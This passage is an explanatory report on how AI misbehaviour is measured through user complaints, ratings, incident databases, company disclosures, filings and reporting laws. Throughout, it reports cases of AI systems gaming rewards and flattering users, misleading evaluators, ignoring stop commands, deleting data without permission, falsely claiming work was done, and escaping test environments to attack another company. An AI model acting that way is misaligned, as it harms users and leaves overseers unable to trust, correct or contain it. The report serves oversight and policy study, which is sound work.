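Under-reporting also makes detection less likely. Suppose that both systems in the invented example develop a new fault that occurs once in every 10,000 uses, or 100 times in a million. If the chances of noticing, blaming and reporting stay the same, the expected number of reports is 0.1 for system A and 0.96 for system B. If people report independently of one another, the chance of receiving at least one report is about 10% for A and 62% for B. A lack of complaints about A would therefore be weak evidence that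 it did not have the fault. If users had no way to notice the fault, they would not report it, however often they used the system.

Toyota's sticking pedals came close to this. The recall covered about 2.3 million vehicles, but by early 2011 NHTSA had identified only one owner complaint that it believed involved the defect. NHTSA had learned of the problem from Toyota's own field reports, and Toyota then approached the agency about it.

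Estimating a rate is harder still, because the analyst has to work backwards from complaints to misbehaviour. If a system has a million uses and 20 complaints, and one case of misbehaviour in 1,000 leads to a complaint, it misbehaved 20,000 times, or in 2% of uses. If one case in 100 does, it misbehaved 2,000 times, or in 0.2% of uses. The analyst can't tell from the complaints alone which figure is right.

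Trends in complaints about a single product are somewhat easier to interpret. NHTSA assumes that, other things being equal, each complaint stands for a constant number of unreported failures, so a new defect should make complaints rise. Publicity breaks this assumption, but a regulator can look for its effect by recording the dates of both the incident and the report. If most of the new reports describe old incidents, people have probably become more willing to report. If most describe recent ones, the product may have become worse, or users may have started to notice failures they used to overlook and blame the product for them.

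## Do user ratings reveal bad behaviour?

User ratings could reveal misbehaviour that users never complain about, because pressing a thumbs-down button takes much less effort than complaining and doesn't require working out what went wrong or who was at fault. But a rating records how a user felt about an answer, which they may have been unable to check. Developers also train AI models on ratings, so users can unintentionally teach a model to misbehave in ways they like.

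### How companies collect and use ratings

Companies that run chatbots have several ways to find out what users think:

- Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons let users rate an answer. When someone presses one on Claude.ai, the website for its chatbot Claude, Anthropic receives the full conversation anonymously.
- In a side-by-side comparison, a user sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one.
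- Retention is the share of users who come back, for example in the second week after first trying a chatbot. It measures reliance rather than approval.
- Satisfaction surveys ask people to score an answer or a product, often on a scale from 1 to 7.

Few users press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose that 90% of users are satisfied, that 1 in 1,000 of them presses thumbs-up, and that 5 in 1,000 dissatisfied users press thumbs-down. Of every 10,000 users, 9 press thumbs-up and 5 press thumbs-down, so only 64% of the ratings are positive. That percentage could also change while the product stayed the same, if satisfied users became more willing to press the button.

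Companies use ratings to choose between models. In an A/B test, they give a new version to a small group of users and compare its ratings with those of the current version. They also use ratings to train models through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers that score well. People can't score every answer, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict the scores people would give.

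### Training on approval

Human ratings can be misleading when people struggle to check answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) showed that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became better at persuading evaluators that wrong answers were right.

The researchers also tried rewarding a model only when its answers were correct or its programs passed every test. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell, so approval alone would not have shown most of the improvement. On the question-answering task, the reward did not depend on how well the model explained its answers, and evaluators often said they were unsure about them as a result.

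In a later experiment at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*) trained a chatbot partly on the heart emojis that ordinary users can attach to its messages. Users add hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. The team trained a reward model to predict which messages would receive a heart, then combined it with two others that scored helpfulness and safety.

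When the team gave hearts the most weight, users left 28% more of them, about 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100. But the chatbot's helpfulness score, which came from a model trained on expert annotators' preferences, fell by 16%. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. With less weight on hearts, users left 9.7% more of them, helpfulness fell by 4%, and the chatbot did not say goodbye over and over.

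Han and colleagues found the needless goodbyes by reading the chatbot's messages, where they are easy to spot. A model that learned to get hearts by agreeing with people's mistakes would be harder to detect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for flattering or agreeing with users too much. OpenAI discourages sycophancy in its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, so it counts as misbehaviour even when the user enjoys it.

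OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

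Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its tests before release measured it. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

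The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. It measured thumbs ratings, among other things, and the update's training had rewarded the model for earning them, so the model was likely to do well on that measure whether or not its answers were good. The expert testers had a better chance of noticing the problem because they were comparing the model with OpenAI's description of how it should behave.

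The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. OpenAI watched user feedback among other signals over the weekend, so the feedback may have helped expose the fault as well as cause it. OpenAI does not say which signal convinced it, or how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings.

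Afterwards, OpenAI said that problems such as deception and unreliability could now block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give expert testers' impressions more weight, and let volunteers try some models early. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help only when users eventually discover that they received bad advice.

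Sycophancy continued after this episode. OpenAI reported changes to reduce it in GPT-5, released in August 2025, but the model remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a benchmark that tests how models give personal advice. Anthropic reported in 2026 that sycophancy had declined from one generation of its models to the next but had not gone away.

### Why users reward flattery

Researchers had suspected for some time that ratings encourage sycophancy. Fortune (2026) quotes a 2024 Anthropic paper that attributed the behaviour partly to people's preference for sycophantic answers.

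Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this preference in two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), and added a third in the version published in *Science* (2026). They first asked 11 AI models about 2,000 personal disputes from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

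In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of these disputes, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the live experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot had instructions to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were among people who received the sycophantic version. Participants rated trust from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

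| Experiment | People | Quality of the reply | Trust in its ability | Trust in its morals | Would use again | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.61 | +0.83 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, human or AI label | 801 | +0.90 | +0.68 | +0.68 | +0.96 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
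| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +0.46 | +0.43 | +0.45 | +0.61 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

In every experiment, people trusted the source of the sycophantic replies more and rated those replies as better, so a company choosing between the two versions by average rating would have picked the sycophantic one. People who received these replies also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those in the sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

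Participants did not seem to realise that the chatbot was taking their side. In the 2025 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues report that people described the sycophantic model as objective or fair about as often as they did the other model. In the second experiment, participants rated the same replies 0.64 points higher for quality when they believed a person had written them. An AI had written all the replies, but some participants were told that the author was a person and others that it was an AI.

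However, the experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of criticism more than a taste for flattery. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. It is also unclear who was at fault in the conflicts from participants' own lives, so the sycophantic chatbot may sometimes have been right. The imagined disputes are better evidence that people prefer bad advice, because the Reddit forum's users had already judged who was in the wrong.

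### Ratings after people act on advice

Participants in these experiments gave ratings before they could see how the advice turned out. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of how ratings differ once people appear to have acted. The four researchers, two of whom were at Anthropic, studied conversations with Claude.

An AI model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by their "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will leave someone with false beliefs, with moral judgments that are not really their own, or with actions that conflict with their values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's suspicion that her partner is manipulating her, then write an angry message for her to send. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations.

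Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

The pattern changed when the conversation suggested that the harm had actually happened. When users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted moral judgments that were not their own, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it. But when users had adopted false beliefs, the share was still above average. Most of these users expressed no regret, and some had ended relationships or lost money because of what they believed.

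This does not show that individual users changed their minds, because the study compared different conversations. The method also partly explains the lower ratings, since the AI model often used expressions of regret to identify people who had acted on bad advice. Someone who regretted a message but never told Claude would not have been included. The result for false beliefs is more informative, because it suggests a person can be harmed and still give a good rating. A company that waited longer before asking for ratings would still miss these cases.

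Sharma and colleagues also tested whether selecting answers with a preference model would reduce such behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies and had Claude produce 32 answers to each. Selecting among these with a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did not substantially increase or reduce the share of disempowering ones.

### Good work that users regret

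An AI agent can also do a task well but take a step that the user would have wanted to approve. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) call the resulting discomfort "delegation regret". They asked 20 computer science students to use OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, for five tasks. In one, the agent drafted an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first.

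After each task, the students rated the agent on five-point scales and described what had been most confusing or risky. They gave the email task an average of 3.70 for success and 3.10 for trust, compared with trust averages of 3.80 to 3.95 for the other tasks. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and their average rating for wanting it to ask first was 4.65.

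The trust rating reflected the problem but was still slightly above the middle of the scale. It revealed less in the scheduling task. Eight students were surprised that the agent had created a file without telling them, but average trust was 3.85, about the same as for the tasks that went smoothly. Answers to a question about whether the agent should have asked first showed the problem with the email much more clearly than the trust ratings did.

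Pochampally and colleagues inferred regret from written comments rather than measuring it on a scale, and asking students what was risky may have prompted them to find something risky. Students commented soon after each task, so it is unclear whether their regret lasted. The email task also had the lowest success rating, which could explain part of the fall in trust.

Regret is also an imperfect sign of misbehaviour. The students' task was to have the agent draft and send an email, so sending one broke no instruction. One student who had told the agent to send the email still thought it should have let someone review the message first.

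### Failures that users can and cannot see

Ratings work best for failures that are obvious to the user. If a chatbot is rude, refuses a reasonable request or writes code that won't run, the user has a reason to press thumbs-down. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down a useful sign that something has gone wrong. Ratings also predict whether new users keep using a chatbot. At Meta, a 10-percentage-point increase in a new user's share of thumbs-down ratings on the first day was associated with 7% lower odds of using the chatbot in the second week.

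Even an obvious problem may not be misbehaviour, though. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalised a chatbot for correctly refusing requests, because users rarely react warmly to a refusal. A developer that trained only on ratings could therefore make its chatbot less safe.

Many failures produce no reaction from the user. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used an AI model to label 100,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. They found failures in about 63% of them. The user gave no sign that anything was wrong in 79% of the failures, the failure was clearly visible from the conversation in 12%, and the remaining 9% were mixed. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often test the answer.

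The 79% probably overstates how many failures users missed. In the most common type, the user left, and some of those users must have noticed the problem. Most of the conversations also contained only one user message, so there was no later message in which the user could object. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of failures without a visible reaction fell to 50%. They also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old questions and found failures in fewer than 10% of the answers. Most of these failures were again invisible, but this is weak evidence about today's users, because no user saw the new answers.

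Users' skill also matters. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reports that 85.6% of failures were invisible among the people least skilled at using AI, compared with 22.1% among highly skilled users. Skilled users had more recorded failures because they objected and asked for corrections more often. The same chatbot could therefore receive worse ratings from programmers than from beginners, even if the beginners accepted more wrong answers.

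Several things might happen after the accountant gives her agent a folder to tidy:

| What the agent does | What she sees that day | Her likely rating | Did it misbehave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to tidy the folder without a good reason | An untidy folder | Thumbs down | Yes |
| Refuses to delete records that the law requires her to keep | A partly tidy folder | Thumbs down | No |
| Deletes invoices she needs without asking | A tidy folder | Thumbs up | Yes |
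| Deletes only duplicates without asking | A tidy folder | Thumbs up | Yes |

If the company asked her again at the end of the month, she might have discovered the missing invoices and would probably change her rating. But if the agent had deleted only duplicates, she would have no reason to change it. The folder would look just as she wanted, and only a record of the agent's actions would show that it had deleted files without asking her.

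## How much misbehaviour do incident reports capture?

Incident reports capture a small part of AI misbehaviour, and nobody yet knows how small. An investigator can still learn far more from a single report than from a thumbs-down. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that companies, users, victims and anyone else who knows about an incident can use a reporting system. In practice, most of the public record comes from four sources, and the accountant's lost invoices would probably not appear in any of them.

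| Source | How an event gets in | Would the lost invoices be there? |
|---|---|---|
| News-based databases | A journalist covers it, then a person or a program adds the article | Only if they made the news |
| Posts by users | A user describes it in public, usually with a screenshot | Only if she posted the agent's messages |
| Voluntary company disclosures | The company finds it and chooses to publish it | Only if the company noticed and thought it important |
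| Mandatory reports | The company finds it and it meets a legal threshold | Almost certainly not |

### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near misses, drawn mostly from press reports. Anyone can submit an event, and the organisers encourage people to submit when in doubt. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new entries from May through July 2026.

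Each entry in the AI Incident Database covers one event, however many articles describe it. On the database's *AI agent systems* page, one entry combines 34 reports about a spying campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent, and another combines 16 reports about a Claude model that compromised a real company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. This stops a famous incident from counting many times, but the number of entries doesn't measure how serious or widespread each problem was.

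The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a larger monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles. In early December 2026, it held about 19,565 incidents and hazards, which are events that could lead to harm.

It is hard to infer the amount of AI misbehaviour from that total, because the monitor includes some events that are not misbehaviour by an AI system and counts hundreds of others as one. One recent entry concerns a Dutch data company that sued OpenAI for using its product database in training, which is a complaint about OpenAI's conduct, not ChatGPT's. Another entry, the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), covers a news story about more than 300 separate cases.

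The OECD also observes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. This share divides incidents by news coverage instead of by use, so it doesn't measure how often AI systems fail. It would fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' profits, even if the systems failed just as often.

Better sorting can make collections of incident reports more useful, but it can't add incidents that nobody reported. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, and a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analysed 202 privacy and ethical incidents and found that developers and users report too few incidents, which leaves much of the reporting to outsiders.

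### Incidents that users post

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for incidents of scheming that journalists would probably miss. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but they also counted "scheming-related" behaviour that was only covert or only misaligned, so an agent that openly ignores an instruction can count.

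They collected posts on X, formerly Twitter, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain words about scheming or express a reaction such as shock, and include an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. They then narrowed the posts down:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a first screening by a language model | 183,420 |
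| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

The paper's abstract calls the 183,420 posts "transcripts", but many of them show no misbehaviour. The first model was instructed to keep borderline posts, since missing a real case was worse than passing a false one. Only about 1 in 200 of the posts it passed later scored 5 or more.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the posts. A post could earn a 5 only if it had a transcript or screenshot with clear evidence and scheming-related behaviour was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary mistake. The model's instructions were to choose the lower score when unsure and to mark down jokes, advertisements and probable misunderstandings. Shaffer Shane and colleagues then merged posts about the same event and removed experiments.

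To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and the model agreed with their joint rating at 0.77. This is reassuring but not decisive, because the sample was small, it deliberately included examples of each behaviour, and the researchers chose Claude Opus 4.6 because it did best on those same posts. Real cases are also so rare among the 183,420 posts that even a low error rate could produce a large share of false alarms. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to 1 in 1,000 of the other posts, about 180 of the 895 would be false alarms.

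Of the 698 incidents, 516 received the minimum qualifying score of 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. In the highest-scoring case, an AI agent published a blog post shaming a volunteer who maintains a popular piece of free software, after he rejected its proposed change. In another case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while ignoring commands to stop. A coding agent twice assured a user it had saved files when it had not, and the user lost the data.

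The harm was mostly limited or easy to reverse, though one agent wiped a whole drive that held years of photographs and client work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that misread instructions might explain some of the worst cases better than scheming does. That matters less for counting misbehaviour as defined here, because breaking an instruction counts whether or not the agent meant to. Their rubric is too strict for this definition because it excludes posts in which an agent probably broke an instruction by mistake.

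The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the 698 incidents, so the two lists clearly draw on different parts of all incidents that occurred. In principle, the overlap between lists can help to estimate how many incidents all of them missed.

### What a fivefold rise can show

Between the first month and the last, the number of incidents rose from 65 to 319, a 4.9-fold increase. The obvious objection is that people may simply have been posting more about AI. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the rise with two measures of posting:

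| Measure | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that mention AI and a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Separate incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |

If incidents had grown only as fast as the posts that passed the first screening, there would have been about 110 in the last month. Greater interest in the subject therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the rise.

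The comparison doesn't show how often AI systems misbehaved per task, because both measures count talk about AI and not how much people used AI agents. Several agents, including OpenClaw, and more capable models came out during the five months. If people gave agents five times as many tasks, incidents would rise about fivefold even if the rate of misbehaviour per task stayed the same.

The share of screened posts that scored 5 or more tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%. A larger share of complaints may have been real, or users may have learned to attach convincing screenshots. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention wider use and changes in reporting as possible explanations, and say that their method cannot measure how likely any model is to scheme.

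The number of reported incidents almost certainly understates the total. Besides passing every step in the reporting formula, a user must have an account on X and be free to share a screenshot. Employees who work with confidential records may not be allowed to share one. People on X are also more likely than most to work in technology, so the collection probably contains too many failures by coding agents and too few in hospitals or schools.

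The project continues as the Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute. It recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the number in June, and more than 1,600 in 2026, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The researchers again cautioned that posts on X give only a partial picture.

The earlier paper had already counted 319 incidents in the month or so to 12 March. If July's total was not far above 300, June's must have been well below the March figure. Either incidents became less frequent between March and June, or the Observatory changed how it counted them. The doubling from June to July is a good reason to read the posts, but it is weak evidence of the trend over a year.

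### What companies disclose

Developers have much better access to failures than users do, because they can read their agents' logs. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI published a 37-page account in August, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis (Fortune, 2026). These reports convey more about the failure than any count of incidents could.

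OpenAI disclosed more cases in September, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It was also introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By 16 October, it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

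The much larger figure comes from *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a September Axios article based on unnamed sources. It reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic.

Dividing 19 by, say, 20,000 does not give the share of its incidents that OpenAI disclosed. OpenAI selected and wrote up the 19 cases, while the tens of thousands come from at least two companies and include both failed and successful attempts. Some come from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave so that they can fix it. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

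The counts also use different units. OpenAI could describe the Hugging Face attack as one case, while a log search might count hundreds of episodes because hundreds of agents took part. Companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even rare misbehaviour produces many episodes. A model that misbehaved in 2% of a million test runs would produce 20,000 episodes, and a company that ran ten times as many tests would find 200,000 at the same rate.

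A rate is more informative than a count of incidents because it takes into account the number of attempts. Mills gives an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document that describes the model's abilities and the results of its safety tests. The model tried to escape its secure test environment in 1.5% of runs. But these runs used tasks that the model could not solve without escaping, so the figure does not apply to ordinary use.

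A company that publishes examples of its models' misbehaviour can look worse than its competitors. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents, 24 of them from public documents. Of those 24, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's count is probably higher because it had described more individual cases in enough detail for METR to include them, rather than because its models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

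Companies also decide which incidents are worth disclosing. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been active on a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had regarded the episode as similar to misalignment it had already described, and that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such events. This explanation is reasonable and the lack of a standard is real, but outsiders could not judge the similarity until someone else revealed the episode.

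The same difficulty applies to reassurances about unpublished incidents. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would disclose more incidents but that none was as severe as those already public, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026). Only people with access to the company's records could check this.

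Delays in discovery and disclosure further distort the record. OpenAI rated two of the cases it published in October as critical, but months had passed before it discovered or disclosed them. An agent breached an Australian government website in June, and the government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Anyone who counted June's incidents in July would have missed it. Totals for recent months will therefore tend to grow, and an apparent improvement may disappear once late cases are reported.

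### What investors learn

Companies listed on a US stock exchange must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested how often incidents that outsiders already knew about could be identified in those filings.

Chincholikar and Chawla started with 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database. They matched 307 to a US-listed company that had developed, deployed or otherwise been linked to the system. The sample covered 21 companies, but Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238 of the incidents. They searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident.

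| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Mentioned only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Discussed the type of technology or harm in general | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

A later review moved one case from the second row to the first, which would make five identified incidents instead of four. The general statements were often only loosely relevant, and 84 of the 278 covered both the technology and the kind of harm involved. For example, a filing might warn that chatbots can make mistakes without mentioning discrimination, the harm that had occurred.

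The few incidents that companies disclosed tended to have large financial effects or lead to legal action. Zillow, a property company, reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million in connection with Cruise, its self-driving car business. Companies disclosed 2 of the 42 severe incidents and 4 of the 215 limited ones, but seven disclosures in total are too few to show whether severity affects disclosure.

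The search seems to have been thorough. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents with no specific disclosure and found no disclosure that they had missed. They did not search press releases outside the filings, company blogs or earnings calls, so some companies may have told investors about incidents through those channels.

None of this shows that a company broke the law. Securities rules generally require companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a faulty answer from a chatbot may injure one person without affecting a large company's value. The study does show that an investor who relied on filings would learn about almost none of the known incidents. Because it began with incidents that had already been publicized, it cannot show how many other failures companies kept private.

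### What companies must report

Laws that require reports could fill some of these gaps, but most cover only serious harm. This table lists the main reporting duties for AI developers as of December 2026.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
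| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developers | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of the system | National regulators | 2 to 15 days | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

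The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

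- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
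- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not apply during a test designed to provoke such deception.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, uses the Hugging Face breach to show the limits of these rules. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold, and the wording of the law suggests why. The agents attacked a company's computers, and nobody has reported a death, an injury or damage close to $1 billion. The fourth category requires no harm, but the model must have deceived its developer and shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A breach of another company's systems need not meet either condition.

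Whether misbehaviour meets the threshold therefore depends heavily on its consequences. If the same agents had entered a hospital's systems and a patient had died, OpenAI might have had to report the attack, even though the agents' conduct would have been much the same. People's blame for autonomous cars also depended strongly on the outcome. A mandatory count with a threshold like this one has the same distortion.

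Even a reported incident may not become public. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services is to publish an annual summary that does not name companies. The reports could help officials investigate a developer, but not help customers compare developers.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act's shorter reporting deadline should produce faster reports, but not necessarily more of them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws the US has passed so far would not cover events like those at OpenAI.

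The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It includes death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code for the most capable models, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines for reporting serious security breaches. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but The Next Web points out that the wiki incident was not clearly a security breach or a case of serious harm. According to GovAI, the EU also does not require independent investigations of incidents or require developers to routinely share what they learn.

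According to GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies themselves and the companies their agents had breached, rather than through existing reporting duties. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases and specifying which records developers must keep.

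### The case against broader duties

Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal by the Future Society, a nonprofit group, for a national US database of AI incidents. Adam Thierer, a critic of broad AI regulation, argued that reporting should focus on critical incidents and warned that a wider system could encourage lawsuits.

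The worry about lawsuits is plausible, because a detailed report is a written admission that something went wrong. A company that expects the report to appear in court may test less or keep fewer notes, so a broad reporting duty could reduce what even the company knows. GovAI proposes piloting a safe harbour, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly. The pilot would need to test whether this protection leads to more candour or just fewer penalties.

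Another objection is that regulators would receive too many reports. If they received 20,000, reading each one for 15 minutes would take 5,000 hours, about three people's work for a year, which a government could easily afford. Investigating each one for two days would take more than 180 people a full year. A broad reporting duty is therefore practical only if regulators can sort reports quickly and leave most of them uninvestigated. They would also have to avoid penalising a company for the number of reports it sends, since a developer that tests its models thoroughly will find more to report.

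Both objections are stronger against requiring a separate report for every episode than against broadening the duty to report in some other way. A regulator could require a full report whenever an agent affects someone outside the company without permission, even if nobody is hurt. For failures inside a test, it could ask for the number of episodes, the number of runs and a description of the test. The Hugging Face breach would then need a full report, but a company could record thousands of failed attempts to leave a test environment in one row of a table.

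## How do liability rules affect blame and disclosure?

Liability rules determine who must pay for a loss. In many US cases, jurors assign each party a percentage of the fault, and courts use those percentages to calculate what each party pays. The rules also affect what outsiders learn about AI misbehaviour, because a company that may have to pay for its system's failures has a reason to look for them but also a reason not to record them.

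### One loss under different rules

Suppose the accountant's agent deletes the only copy of a client's sales records, costing the client $100,000. The client had ignored the accountant's advice to keep his own copies. He sues both the accountant, who used the agent, and the company that built and sold it.

Under negligence law, the client must show that a defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused a foreseeable loss. He might argue that a careful company would have blocked deletions that the user had not approved. Under strict liability for products, he would have to show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused his loss, but not that the company was careless.

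Other rules determine how much he receives and from whom. Suppose the jury finds the client 10% at fault, the company 20% and the accountant 70%.

- Comparative fault reduces his compensation by his own share, so he can recover $90,000.
- Contributory negligence, which a few US states still apply, gives him nothing because he was partly at fault.
- Proportionate liability makes each defendant pay only its own share. If the accountant has no money, he gets $20,000 from the company and nothing from her.
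- Joint and several liability lets him collect the full $90,000 from either defendant. The company would have to pay it all if the accountant could not.

Many states reduce a client's damages by the client's share of the blame, but award nothing once that share reaches a threshold. Under one common version of this rule, called comparative fault, a client who lost $100,000 recovers $51,000 if 49% to blame and nothing if 50% to blame.

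### Where blame for the AI goes

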